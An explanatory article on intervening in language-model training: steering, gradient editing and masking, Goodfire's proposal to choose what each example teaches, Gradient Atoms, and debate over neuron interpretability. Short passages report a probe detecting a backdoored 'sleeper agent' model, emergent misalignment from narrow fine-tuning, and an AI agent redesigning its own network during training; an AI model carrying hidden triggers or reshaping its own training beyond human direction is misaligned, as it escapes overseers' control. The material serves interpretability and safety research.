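# Intervening inside a neural network while it trains

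## What happens in a training step and where it can be changed

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on data, measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and moving every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers normally choose the data and the measure of error at the start, let the procedure run, and examine the model once it has finished. If the finished model flatters its users, for example, they train it further to remove that behavior.

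In training-time intervention, researchers read some of the network's internal state and change the activations, gradients, weights, reward or data of a run so that the model learns something different from what it otherwise would have. Most of this work dates from 2024 to 2026 and concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The methods differ mainly in which part of a training step they change.

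### One step in order

A step begins with the forward pass. A batch of examples enters the network, and each layer computes new numbers from the numbers the previous layer produced. These intermediate numbers are the activations. Today's language models are nearly all transformers, and in a transformer the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the rule for layer ℓ roughly as

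h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so an early layer's output remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

At the end of the forward pass, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss reduces these probabilities to one number, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over positions. A probability of 0.25 for the right token gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69.

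The backward pass then works from the output towards the input. Using the chain rule of calculus, it computes how much the loss would change if any given number in the network changed slightly. That rate of change is a gradient. Finally, each weight moves a small distance against its own gradient:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Practical optimisers refine this update. Adam, a common choice, rescales the gradient for each weight. The training software discards the activations, and the next step starts with a new batch and slightly different weights.

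### Two kinds of gradient

Weights persist from one input to the next, whereas each activation belongs to a single input. Gradients can be taken with respect to either. An activation gradient is the change in the loss per unit change in an activation. A parameter gradient is the change in the loss per unit change in a weight, and the update uses this gradient.

Parameter gradients are computed from activation gradients. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight w to produce the activation h, the gradient for w is the gradient at h multiplied by x. When the activation gradient is 0.2 and x is 3, the weight's gradient is 0.6. When x is 0, the weight's gradient is 0, however large the activation gradient is. Altering an activation during training therefore changes the update in two ways. It changes the error that flows back through the network, and it changes the inputs that later layers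 multiply that error by.

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, use an example to show how activations and gradients differ. Suppose the next word of a sentence could be "she" or "he". The activations just before that word are identical in both cases, since the network has not yet received it. The gradients there already differ, because the loss depends on that word.

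Drechsel and Herbold then compared activation values, activation gradients and parameter gradients across 15 tasks and ten language models. They used each signal to build a direction for each concept, then tested how well the direction detected the concept and how strongly it changed the model's output. Activation values were best for detection, and gradients were best for intervention. A direction averaged from activation gradients had roughly twice the effect of the corresponding direction from activation values, although most of that advantage disappeared without careful choice of layer. They intervened only on finished models of at most 9 billion parameters and measured the effect at a single target token. The result is a reason to consider intervening on gradients, but it does not establish that editing them during training works better.

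### Features, directions, probes and adapters

An activation vector in a modern model has thousands of entries, and a single entry is seldom interpretable on its own because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that accompany a concept and change related behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. A feature is often a direction in the space of activations. For example, pushing the residual stream along a refusal direction makes a chat model more likely to decline requests, and pushing it the opposite way makes the model less likely to do so. Barez and colleagues warn that finding such a direction does not show that it is the only place where the model represents refusal. Blocking one representation of a concept during training may therefore leave others available.

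A trait direction, also known as a persona vector, is a direction for a behavioural tendency such as sycophancy. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, use a recipe that needs only a few ingredients. For the trait "evil", they prompt a model to answer questions in an evil persona and then in a persona of the opposite kind, and a second model filters out answers that do not fit. They run the original model on both sets, average its activations over the tokens of the responses, and subtract:

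v = mean activation on trait responses − mean activation on anti-trait responses

This gives one vector v per layer. We can measure how far an activation extends along v, or add v to the activations.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The simplest kind converts a weighted sum of the activations into a prediction. In 2024 work described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They took the difference in activations between paired prompts in which an assistant answers yes or no to a question, such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99 percent, so a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more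 than 99 times in 100. A good probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it.

With probes and trait directions the researcher decides in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, typically several times as long as the activation vector. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of coefficients z, its decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h, and in the standard version training minimises

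‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, with its strength set by λ, keeps most coefficients at zero. On a passage of French contract law, an entry for French and another for legal obligations might be active, with nearly all the rest inactive. People or other models then label the entries by looking at the text that activates them. According to Barez and colleagues, 10 to 50 percent of the entries in a badly tuned dictionary may never or hardly ever activate, and a general feature can fail to appear because a more specific one has taken over its role. An intervention that works through the dictionary cannot target a concept the dictionary missed.

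A low-rank adapter is a small set of new weights that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. For a large weight matrix W, training learns two thin matrices A and B, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 64 has about 524,000 trainable numbers, about 97 percent fewer than the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Grant and colleagues use rank-64 adapters throughout. *MetaSteer* (2026), which is about controlling models at run time, contrasts adapters, which persist across inputs, with ordinary steering, which alters the activations as the model runs.

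### The stages of training

Language models go through several kinds of training, all of which use the same four-part step. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text. The resulting "base" model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares models before and after the later stages, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then wanders through loosely related facts and scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

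Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, more selective dataset. Instruction fine-tuning keeps the same next-token loss but uses only questions with good answers. Preference training instead uses comparisons, in which people or another model mark one response to a prompt as better and another as worse. Developers can then train a reward model to predict those judgements, or adjust the language model directly on the pairs, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. Lambert points out that instruction fine-tuning adjusts the model token by token, whereas preference training works on whole responses and also provides examples of what to avoid.

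In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a scorer, such as a reward model or an automatic check that a mathematical answer is correct, rates them. In the simplest version, the update raises the probability of responses that scored above average and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the difference. The reward multiplies the gradient, so the backward pass need not run through the scorer. "Post-training" usually means everything after pretraining, and people often use "fine-tuning" nearly as broadly.

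### Where a step can change

It is useful to write the weight update with a little more detail:

change in θ = −η Σᵢ wᵢ (mᵢ ⊙ gᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the parameter gradient from example i, and wᵢ is how much that example counts. The mask mᵢ is a list of ones and zeros multiplied entry by entry with the gradient, so example i can change only the weights where the mask is one. In ordinary training, every example counts equally and every mask is all ones.

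The weight wᵢ sets how much each example influences the training step. Dropping an example sets its weight to zero, and a subtler approach raises some weights and lowers others. Patterning uses this approach to encourage or prevent the growth of a particular internal circuit, a group of components that carries out one computation together.

Researchers can also intervene on the activations. In preventative steering, they add a multiple of a trait direction to the residual stream during the forward pass, replacing h with h + εv, and remove it once training is over. The aim is to keep the weights from learning the trait themselves. The update rule stays the same, but the gradients gᵢ change because the backward pass computes them from the altered activations. *MetaSteer* cautions that although the residual stream is convenient because it is accessible throughout the forward pass, a change there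 can affect many downstream computations at once, and so may do more than intended.

Researchers can also let the forward pass run normally and edit the gradient itself. Grant and colleagues tested an explanation this way by forcing the sign of the activation gradient's component along the "evil" direction and checking whether the model still acquired the trait. A more ambitious use would be to choose, for each example, which parts of what it teaches the model should learn.

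The mask mᵢ determines which weights can change. Gradient routing sets the mask based on each example's content, so that chosen data can update only a chosen region of the network, which developers can later switch off. Low-rank adapters also restrict which weights change, but they are used to save memory, and the restriction is the same for every example.

The remaining place to intervene is the reward, if training uses one. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, describes work on hallucinations in which a probe supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the model rather than from the model being trained. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead subtracts an unwanted concept's estimated contribution from the reward or preference signal.

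These locations are connected. Every change to the activations also changes the gradients, and gradient routing controls the weights through the gradients. The classification is based on where the researcher acts, but the effects spread from there.

### Within a step, between steps, after the run

Interventions differ in when they act as well as where. Steering, gradient edits and masks act within a training step, while the forward and backward passes run, so they affect the update that would otherwise have taught the network something unwanted.

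Other interventions act between steps. Developers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, measure something about each one, and adjust the rest of the run accordingly. Barez and colleagues propose a loop for doing this. Developers first set an acceptable range for some quantity, then monitor it at each checkpoint. If it leaves the range, they intervene, perhaps by changing the mixture of data or returning to an earlier checkpoint, and then test whether the problem has gone and stays gone as training continues. Barez and colleagues cite persona vectors as an example of each part of the loop during fine-tuning, but report that no published system runs the whole loop at scale.

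Correction after the run starts from the weights that training produced. It includes post-hoc fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further to remove a behaviour it has already learned, and steering the model whenever someone uses it. How well these repairs hold up has to be tested, because it cannot be inferred from their timing alone.

Many training-time interventions are made during fine-tuning, so the term does not separate pretraining from fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer conversations, some of which contain flattery. If it adds a sycophancy direction to the activations during that run, it is changing the updates, which is a training-time intervention. If it instead fine-tunes as usual, finds that the model flatters users, and trains it again on corrected conversations, it is repairing the result of the earlier updates. This repair is not a training-time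 intervention, even though it also happens in fine-tuning.

Work concentrates on this stage for practical reasons. Goodfire expects most of the early benefit in post-training, since by then most of the model's representations have formed and can be studied with interpretability tools. The same essay lists drift as an open problem: the meaning of a model's components can shift during training, leaving a probe or dictionary out of date. Drift is probably worse early in pretraining, when the representations are still forming. Compute presumably matters too. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, though post-training's share of compute has risen considerably since.

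One exception is Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Its developers placed four short steering phases near the start of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In these phases they injected concepts into the model and trained a dedicated concept layer to register them. In a comparison run of 10 billion tokens, adding the phases improved every score on a steering benchmark and left general capabilities mostly unchanged. The purpose was to make the model easier to steer later, not to keep a trait out. Another exception is Rathi and Radford's method for filtering pretraining data, reported by Barez and colleagues. It labels individual tokens with sparse autoencoders, uses the labels to train classifiers that need little compute, and removes the tokens associated with an unwanted capability.

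### A toy example

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, small enough to follow by hand. It has two internal values, h1 and h2, and one output t, which stands for how strongly the model expresses some trait:

t = h1 + 0.2 h2

The training data exhibit the trait, so the target for t is 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(t − 1)². Both internal values, h1 and h2, start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5. For simplicity, gradient descent updates h1 and h2 directly, as if they were weights that the network copies into its activations. The activation gradient and the parameter gradient are then the same.

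By the chain rule, the gradient is (t − 1) for h1 and 0.2(t − 1) for h2. At the start t is 0, so the gradients are −1 and −0.2. Moving against them at a rate of 0.5 takes h1 to 0.5 and h2 to 0.1. The output becomes 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52, and the error shrinks from 1 to 0.48.

Every later step shrinks the error, e = 1 − t, by the same factor. A step adds 0.5e to h1 and 0.1e to h2, which raises t by 0.5e + 0.02e = 0.52e and leaves an error of 0.48e. After n steps the error is therefore 0.48 to the power n.

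| Step | h1 | h2 | Output t | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.148 | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.171 | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.961 | 0.192 | 0.999 | 0.00065 |

After ten steps the model has learned the trait almost perfectly, with h1 supplying about 96 percent of the output and h2 the other 4 percent. The h2 route is weak because the output gives it only a fifth of the weight it gives h1. That smaller weight also makes h2's gradient a fifth as large, so h2 grows more slowly. Its gradient is not zero, though, and fades only because learning through h1 removes the error that drives both routes.

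## Goodfire's proposal to choose what each example teaches

In ordinary training, an example that contains several lessons teaches all of them. In a February 2026 essay for Goodfire, Thomas McGrath proposed that developers should be able to choose which of those lessons a model learns. McGrath calls this aim "intentional design". The essay mostly sets out a research programme, and it doesn't describe the method behind its most important technical claim.

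Control engineers call a system open-loop if it follows settings fixed in advance, like a heater on a timer, and closed-loop if it measures its own results and responds to them, like a heater with a thermostat. McGrath argues that training is usually closer to open-loop. If developers dislike the result of a run, they change the setup and pay for another run.

Gradient descent already has a feedback loop, since each update responds to the current error. But the error measures only how far the outputs were from the targets, and many different internal changes would reduce it. For example, a model can get a set of arithmetic questions right by learning arithmetic or by memorising the answers. McGrath wants to measure which of these changes an example is causing and act on that measurement before the training run ends.

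Developers usually try to prevent unwanted lessons by guessing which accidental patterns a dataset contains, then adding enough varied data to dilute them. McGrath thinks this is unreliable, and cites work by Owain Evans's group on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Few people would have predicted that by reading the training data. In reinforcement learning, developers cannot even read the data in advance, because the model generates it during training.

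### The pirate example

Suppose the training text shows a model doing basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths, and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. McGrath uses a sparse autoencoder to split the update into parts with names. For each feature f in the dictionary, the calculation is

A(f) = (1/T) Σₜ zₜ(f) ⟨d(f), gₜ⟩

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, zₜ(f) is how active the feature is at token t, d(f) is the feature's direction in the residual stream, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at that token. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way.

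The dictionary rewrites the residual stream as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its activation. Making feature f one percent more active at token t therefore adds 0.01 zₜ(f) d(f) to the residual stream, which changes the loss by about 0.01 zₜ(f) ⟨d(f), gₜ⟩. The score is the average of this effect over the text, without the 0.01. If the score is negative, a stronger feature would lower the loss, so training on the text tends to favour the feature.

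In an invented example with three tokens, the pirate feature has activations of 2, 0 and 3, and the inner products are −0.4, −0.5 and −0.2. The products are −0.8, 0 and −0.6, which average to about −0.47. The gradient's push toward the pirate direction is strongest at the second token, but that token contributes nothing because the feature is inactive there. The score therefore leaves out features that training would activate for the first time. This matters less for pirate speech, since the feature is already active while the model reads pirate text.

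The score has other limitations. It uses activation gradients, whereas the update uses parameter gradients, and a concept missing from the dictionary gets no score. Averaging over the text lets positive and negative effects cancel. Perhaps the largest limitation is that the score describes only the text being scored. It would be the same whether or not a model trained on pirate maths went on to talk like a pirate about the weather. McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky" and asks for better ones.

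Even so, the breakdown shows effects of the text that the loss does not. Besides features for maths and pirate speech, the text strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So". These have little to do with either, and nobody would have chosen to teach them.

### From a breakdown to a choice

The next step is to keep only some of the items on this list. For example, a user might complain, "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate". A system could match the complaint to the labelled pirate features, and a selection algorithm could then remove their contribution to the update while keeping the maths. McGrath suggests that the algorithm might even reverse their contribution, so that examples of pirate speech would train the model not to talk that way.

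There are easier ways to solve this particular problem. McGrath mentions writing maths solutions without the pirate speech, or pairing the two styles and using direct preference optimisation. But each requires new data for every unwanted habit, whereas selection would work on the existing example, inside the training loop. Selection would also make better use of feedback. A reward is a single number, and the update spreads it over everything that happened to accompany the response, but a critic can say in a sentence which part was wrong.

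In the most ambitious version, the feedback comes from a second language model with a constitution, a written statement of how the model in training should behave. The second model examines what each input would teach and chooses what the model in training should generalise from it. McGrath's version uses the written principles to guide the backward pass itself, whereas Constitutional AI, an established method, uses them to help produce the training signal from outside the network.

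This would depend heavily on accurate labels. If an entry labelled "pirate speech" also responds to sea voyages, rejecting it would also remove some of what the example teaches about sea voyages. The overseer would also have to read a report on every input, which would make training more expensive.

McGrath expects some readers to object that this is a return to building AI by hand. According to the "Bitter Lesson", a well-known argument in the field, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. McGrath replies that intentional design would apply additional computation to backpropagation, which is as general a method as machine learning has, without specifying how the network should solve a problem. That seems a fair answer as long as interpretation improves with more computation, which McGrath expects but does not demonstrate.

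### Why deleting a direction fails

The obvious selection algorithm is to delete the pirate component from the gradient. If v is a vector of length one along the pirate direction, the researcher replaces the gradient g with

g − ⟨v, g⟩ v

and lets the backward pass continue. The new gradient has no component along v. According to McGrath, this eventually fails when the data require the concept, because the model finds another way to express it.

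The toy model, with output t = h1 + 0.2 h2, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, shows why. If a researcher sets the gradient for h1 to zero at every step, h1 never moves, but the gradient for h2 is still 0.2(t − 1). Writing the error as e = 1 − t, each step adds 0.1e to h2, which raises the output by 0.02e and leaves an error of 0.98e. After n steps the error is 0.98ⁿ.

| Step | h1 | h2 | Output t | Error |
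|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.915 | 0.183 | 0.817 |
| 50 | 0 | 3.18 | 0.636 | 0.364 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.34 | 0.867 | 0.133 |
| 200 | 0 | 4.91 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

After 200 steps, the model expresses the trait at 98 percent of full strength, all of it through h2. In ordinary training, h2 levelled off at about 0.19. With h1 blocked, the error persists and h2 grows to roughly 25 times that size. A researcher who monitored only h1 would conclude that the model had not learned the trait.

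Blocking h1 does slow learning. The error takes 37 steps to fall to 0.48, compared with one step in ordinary training. A short fine-tuning run might therefore end before the second route matters much. Experiments are needed to show how well deletion works in practice, and Grant and colleagues have run some in a real model.

A real network also has far more than two routes. Deleting a direction at one layer stops earlier layers from receiving that part of the error, but later layers still get their full gradients and can learn to produce the trait from other information in the residual stream. The earlier layers can encode the concept along a different direction.

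McGrath's principle for avoiding these problems is "not fighting backprop". The toy model suggests that one way to follow it is to supply the missing output from outside the weights during training. The remaining error is what makes h2 grow, so without that error, the gradient would not push either h1 or h2 to grow.

### What has appeared since the essay

McGrath writes that algorithms exist that allow a real choice over what each example teaches, and that in Goodfire's experiments training has not so far bypassed certain changes to the flow of gradients. The essay names patterning, positive preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing as inspirations, and says that Goodfire's own techniques handle relatively simple behaviours and small circuits. It describes neither the algorithms nor the experiments, so other researchers cannot use it to check the company's report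 of its own results.

Goodfire's research list up to June 2026 includes *Features as Rewards*, the hallucination work promised in the essay; *Predictive Data Debugging*, which concerns the data before training starts; and *Anatomy of Post-Training*, which edits the reward or preference signal. These methods change what the model trains on or what it is rewarded for. No title on the list describes a method for accepting one part of an example's gradient and rejecting another.

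*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes SAERL, a method developed elsewhere that is the most similar to the pirate calculation. SAERL chooses data for reinforcement learning. A small model writes responses to each training problem, and SAERL projects the gradients at each token of those responses onto the directions of a sparse autoencoder. This gives a profile of how the problem would change the model, feature by feature, which SAERL uses to select problems. Because it keeps or drops whole examples, it could not separate the maths from the pirate speech if both occurred in every example.

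doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes another form of closed-loop training, in which an AI agent reads the network's internal state during training and changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. On CLRS-Text, a dataset of classical algorithms, a transformer handled the input sizes it had trained on but failed at sizes in between. The agent wrote small programs and added them to the network as new layers during training, and accuracy at the in-between sizes rose from 33 to 79 percent. The company also had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as the agent in its own training, which raised the model's accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions from 64 to 71 percent.

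These experiments show that an agent can read a network's internals during a run and make changes that improve its capability, but not that the agent can keep an unwanted trait out. They are also relevant to a worry McGrath raises, that interpretability might help AI systems improve themselves. McGrath says Goodfire is not trying to do this, whereas doubleAI looks forward to models that train and redesign themselves while people set only the goal and the rules.

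### Gradient Atoms

The pirate calculation starts with a dictionary of activations and measures how the gradient aligns with it. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), published in March, builds the dictionary from gradients instead. The method comes from training data attribution, the study of which training documents caused a given behaviour. Someone normally has to name the behaviour before an attribution method can score every document against it. Rosser wanted to find out what a dataset teaches a model without naming any behaviours in advance.

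The procedure starts with the parameter gradient gᵢ for each document i. Raw gradients are hard to compare, because the loss is far more sensitive to some directions in weight space than to others, and those directions would dominate any analysis. Rosser therefore estimates the sensitivity with an approximation called EKFAC. For each block of weights, the method keeps the 50 leading directions Q of that estimate and rescales the gradient along each one:

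ĝᵢ = Qᵀgᵢ / √(λ + ε)

λ holds the estimated sensitivities, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. After this, a step of a given size in any direction changes the loss by roughly the same amount. The method scales each result to length one and learns a dictionary in which a few entries suffice for each document:

ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ

The entries dⱼ are the atoms, and most of the coefficients αᵢⱼ are zero. To judge whether an atom is meaningful, Rosser takes the 20 documents that use it most and averages the pairwise cosine similarity between their original gradients. This average is the atom's coherence, and a high value suggests that the documents push the weights the same way. The last step reverses the projection to turn an atom back into a change to the model's weights.

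Rosser applied this to Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions and responses with low-rank adapters that had 2.2 million trainable weights. The whole procedure took about 25 minutes. Five of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5. They corresponded to short factual questions, grammar editing, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. Another 38 fell between 0.1 and 0.5. Rosser regards most of the remaining 457 as noise or very broad mixtures.

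The atoms grouped documents by the kind of task and seldom by subject, so there was one for arithmetic but none for history. Some also captured format, with separate atoms for bulleted and numbered lists. Rosser then added five of the atoms to the weights, or subtracted them, at several strengths. The table gives the share of 100 test answers that showed each behaviour, first for the unchanged model and then at the most effective settings in each direction.

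| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Writing code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 percent is hard to explain unless that atom captures something real about how the model makes lists. The falls are weaker evidence, because simple text patterns detected each behaviour and a damaged model would also stop producing many of those patterns. Rosser reports that the strongest yes/no changes did make the model incoherent. A comparison with random weight changes of the same size would help, but the paper does not include one. An atom's coherence score turned out to be a poor guide to how well it steers, since the bulleted-list atom had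 one of the lowest scores of the five.

For McGrath's purposes, Gradient Atoms gives a better list of what the data teach, because it works with the gradients that actually change the weights. However, it does not provide a way to choose which of those things the model learns. Rosser analysed a model after it had been fine-tuned, then edited its weights. Someone could subtract an atom from each gradient during training, but that would again be deleting a direction, this time in weight space, so the same objection would apply. It is also unclear whether the method would find a trait such as flattery, which can appear in many kinds of task. Rosser suggests that data more natural than instructions and answers might yield different atoms.

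### What the proposal still needs

McGrath acknowledges that much is still missing. Better ways to read gradients are near the top of the list, since few researchers have worked on them. Sparse autoencoders are also limited because they describe activations as sums of straight directions, while networks arrange some concepts along curved surfaces. A dictionary of directions may break such a surface into many separate entries. McGrath wants tools that split up the weights as well as the activations. Goodfire has since published papers on the last two subjects, including *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, both from May 2026.

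Circuits pose a harder problem. Suppressing a feature is a fairly crude change, and many behaviours depend on how several features combine. For example, to teach a model to be cautious about medical doses but not recipes, developers would need to understand the computation that connects caution to the subject. McGrath thinks the field is only beginning to learn how to do this, and expects developers to control broad traits such as verbosity or caution first.

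Reinforcement learning adds the problem of long responses. A model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a reward, and it picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Gradients do not pass through that random choice, so a calculation like the one for pirate speech cannot trace the effect of an early token on everything that followed. There are also far too many possible responses to inspect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) approaches the problem by studying behaviour. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Developers could use those measurements to decide where to intervene, even without examining the network's internals.

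A closed loop is also particularly vulnerable to drift, because every intervention relies on labels made for an earlier version of the model. McGrath adds that the parts of a network adapt to one another as they change. If the label for "pirate speech" is out of date, the overseer will remove the wrong lesson, and the error will carry over into later steps.

McGrath sees one advantage in using interpretability tools to shape training, because researchers can then at least check whether the model came out as they intended, whereas they have struggled to agree on what would count as progress in understanding a network.

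### Whether networks have legible parts

All of this assumes that a network has parts that people can attach meanings to. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks do have such parts, and that these are the network's own neurons. Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, had earlier helped establish the opposite view.

That view grew out of work on polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that seem unrelated. One in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, studying neurons directly won't work, and researchers need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. Cammarata now thinks the evidence for this was misread. Almost none of the neurons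 in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99 to 100 percent were after the architecture was improved without changing the model's size or training data.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far the audit extends into weak activations.

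If the claim holds, it would help McGrath considerably, because a neuron, unlike an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, has its own weights. A researcher who understood the neurons could read a gradient neuron by neuron and accept or reject the change to each one.

The reaction was mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three critical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not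 think it changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also objected that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. Nanda's team had already shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, just as a person can know every word in a book without following its argument. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that we still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

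In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including McGrath and Cammarata, published more evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those blocks on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Telling them from other passages on a similar subject would be a stricter test, though. When the judge simulated a neuron's activations from its description, the simulation restored 73 percent of the performance that could be restored after removing the neuron.

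An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), then tested the sparsity result on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, which agrees with Goodfire's general picture. But the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether 90 percent of neurons have one main job, but plans to do so next.

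The rising number is a problem for any method that judges each part separately. An overseer with a constitution could not consider 286,000 neurons for every token of training text, so it would need some way to group them, and the groups would need reliable meanings too. McGrath's proposal also requires that a correct description of a neuron predict what the model will generalise from a change to that neuron's weights, and no one has shown that it does.

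### Goodfire's commercial interest

Goodfire would benefit commercially if AI companies believed that networks can be understood and that interpretability can steer training. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes repeated talks in the summer of 2026 between Goodfire, which Anthropic backs, and OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

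On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would evaluate its models from within the company. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire will mainly monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment. Its findings will go primarily to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement is a reason to give more weight to results that outsiders can reproduce than to the algorithms Goodfire has mentioned but not described, though it doesn't make McGrath's or Cammarata's claims wrong.

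## Adding or removing a trait's direction during fine-tuning

Preventative steering gives a model an unwanted trait during training and takes it away afterwards. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed it in *Persona Vectors* (2025) as a way to train on data that would otherwise make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination (stating invented things as fact). Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues published in the same month, instead removes the directions for an unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. Each method has worked well in some experiments and poorly in others, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether the training data require the trait.

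### Building a trait direction

A trait direction is the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of answers, but this definition doesn't specify where the answers come from. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Chen's procedure in *Inoculation Adapters* to compare it with their own method, and their version shows how much work it takes to produce a single direction.

A strong language model first writes five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its opposite. The same model also writes 50 questions likely to bring out the trait. The model to be trained answers every question ten times under each prompt, giving 5,000 answers. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. A pair of answers is kept only if the one written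 under the trait prompt scores at least 50 for the trait, the one written under the opposite prompt scores below 50, and both score at least 50 for coherence.

For each of five pairs of prompts, the researchers subtract one prompt's mean activations from the other's, then average the five differences. They use the layer where steering with this average changes behaviour most. This is layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba used in most of these experiments.

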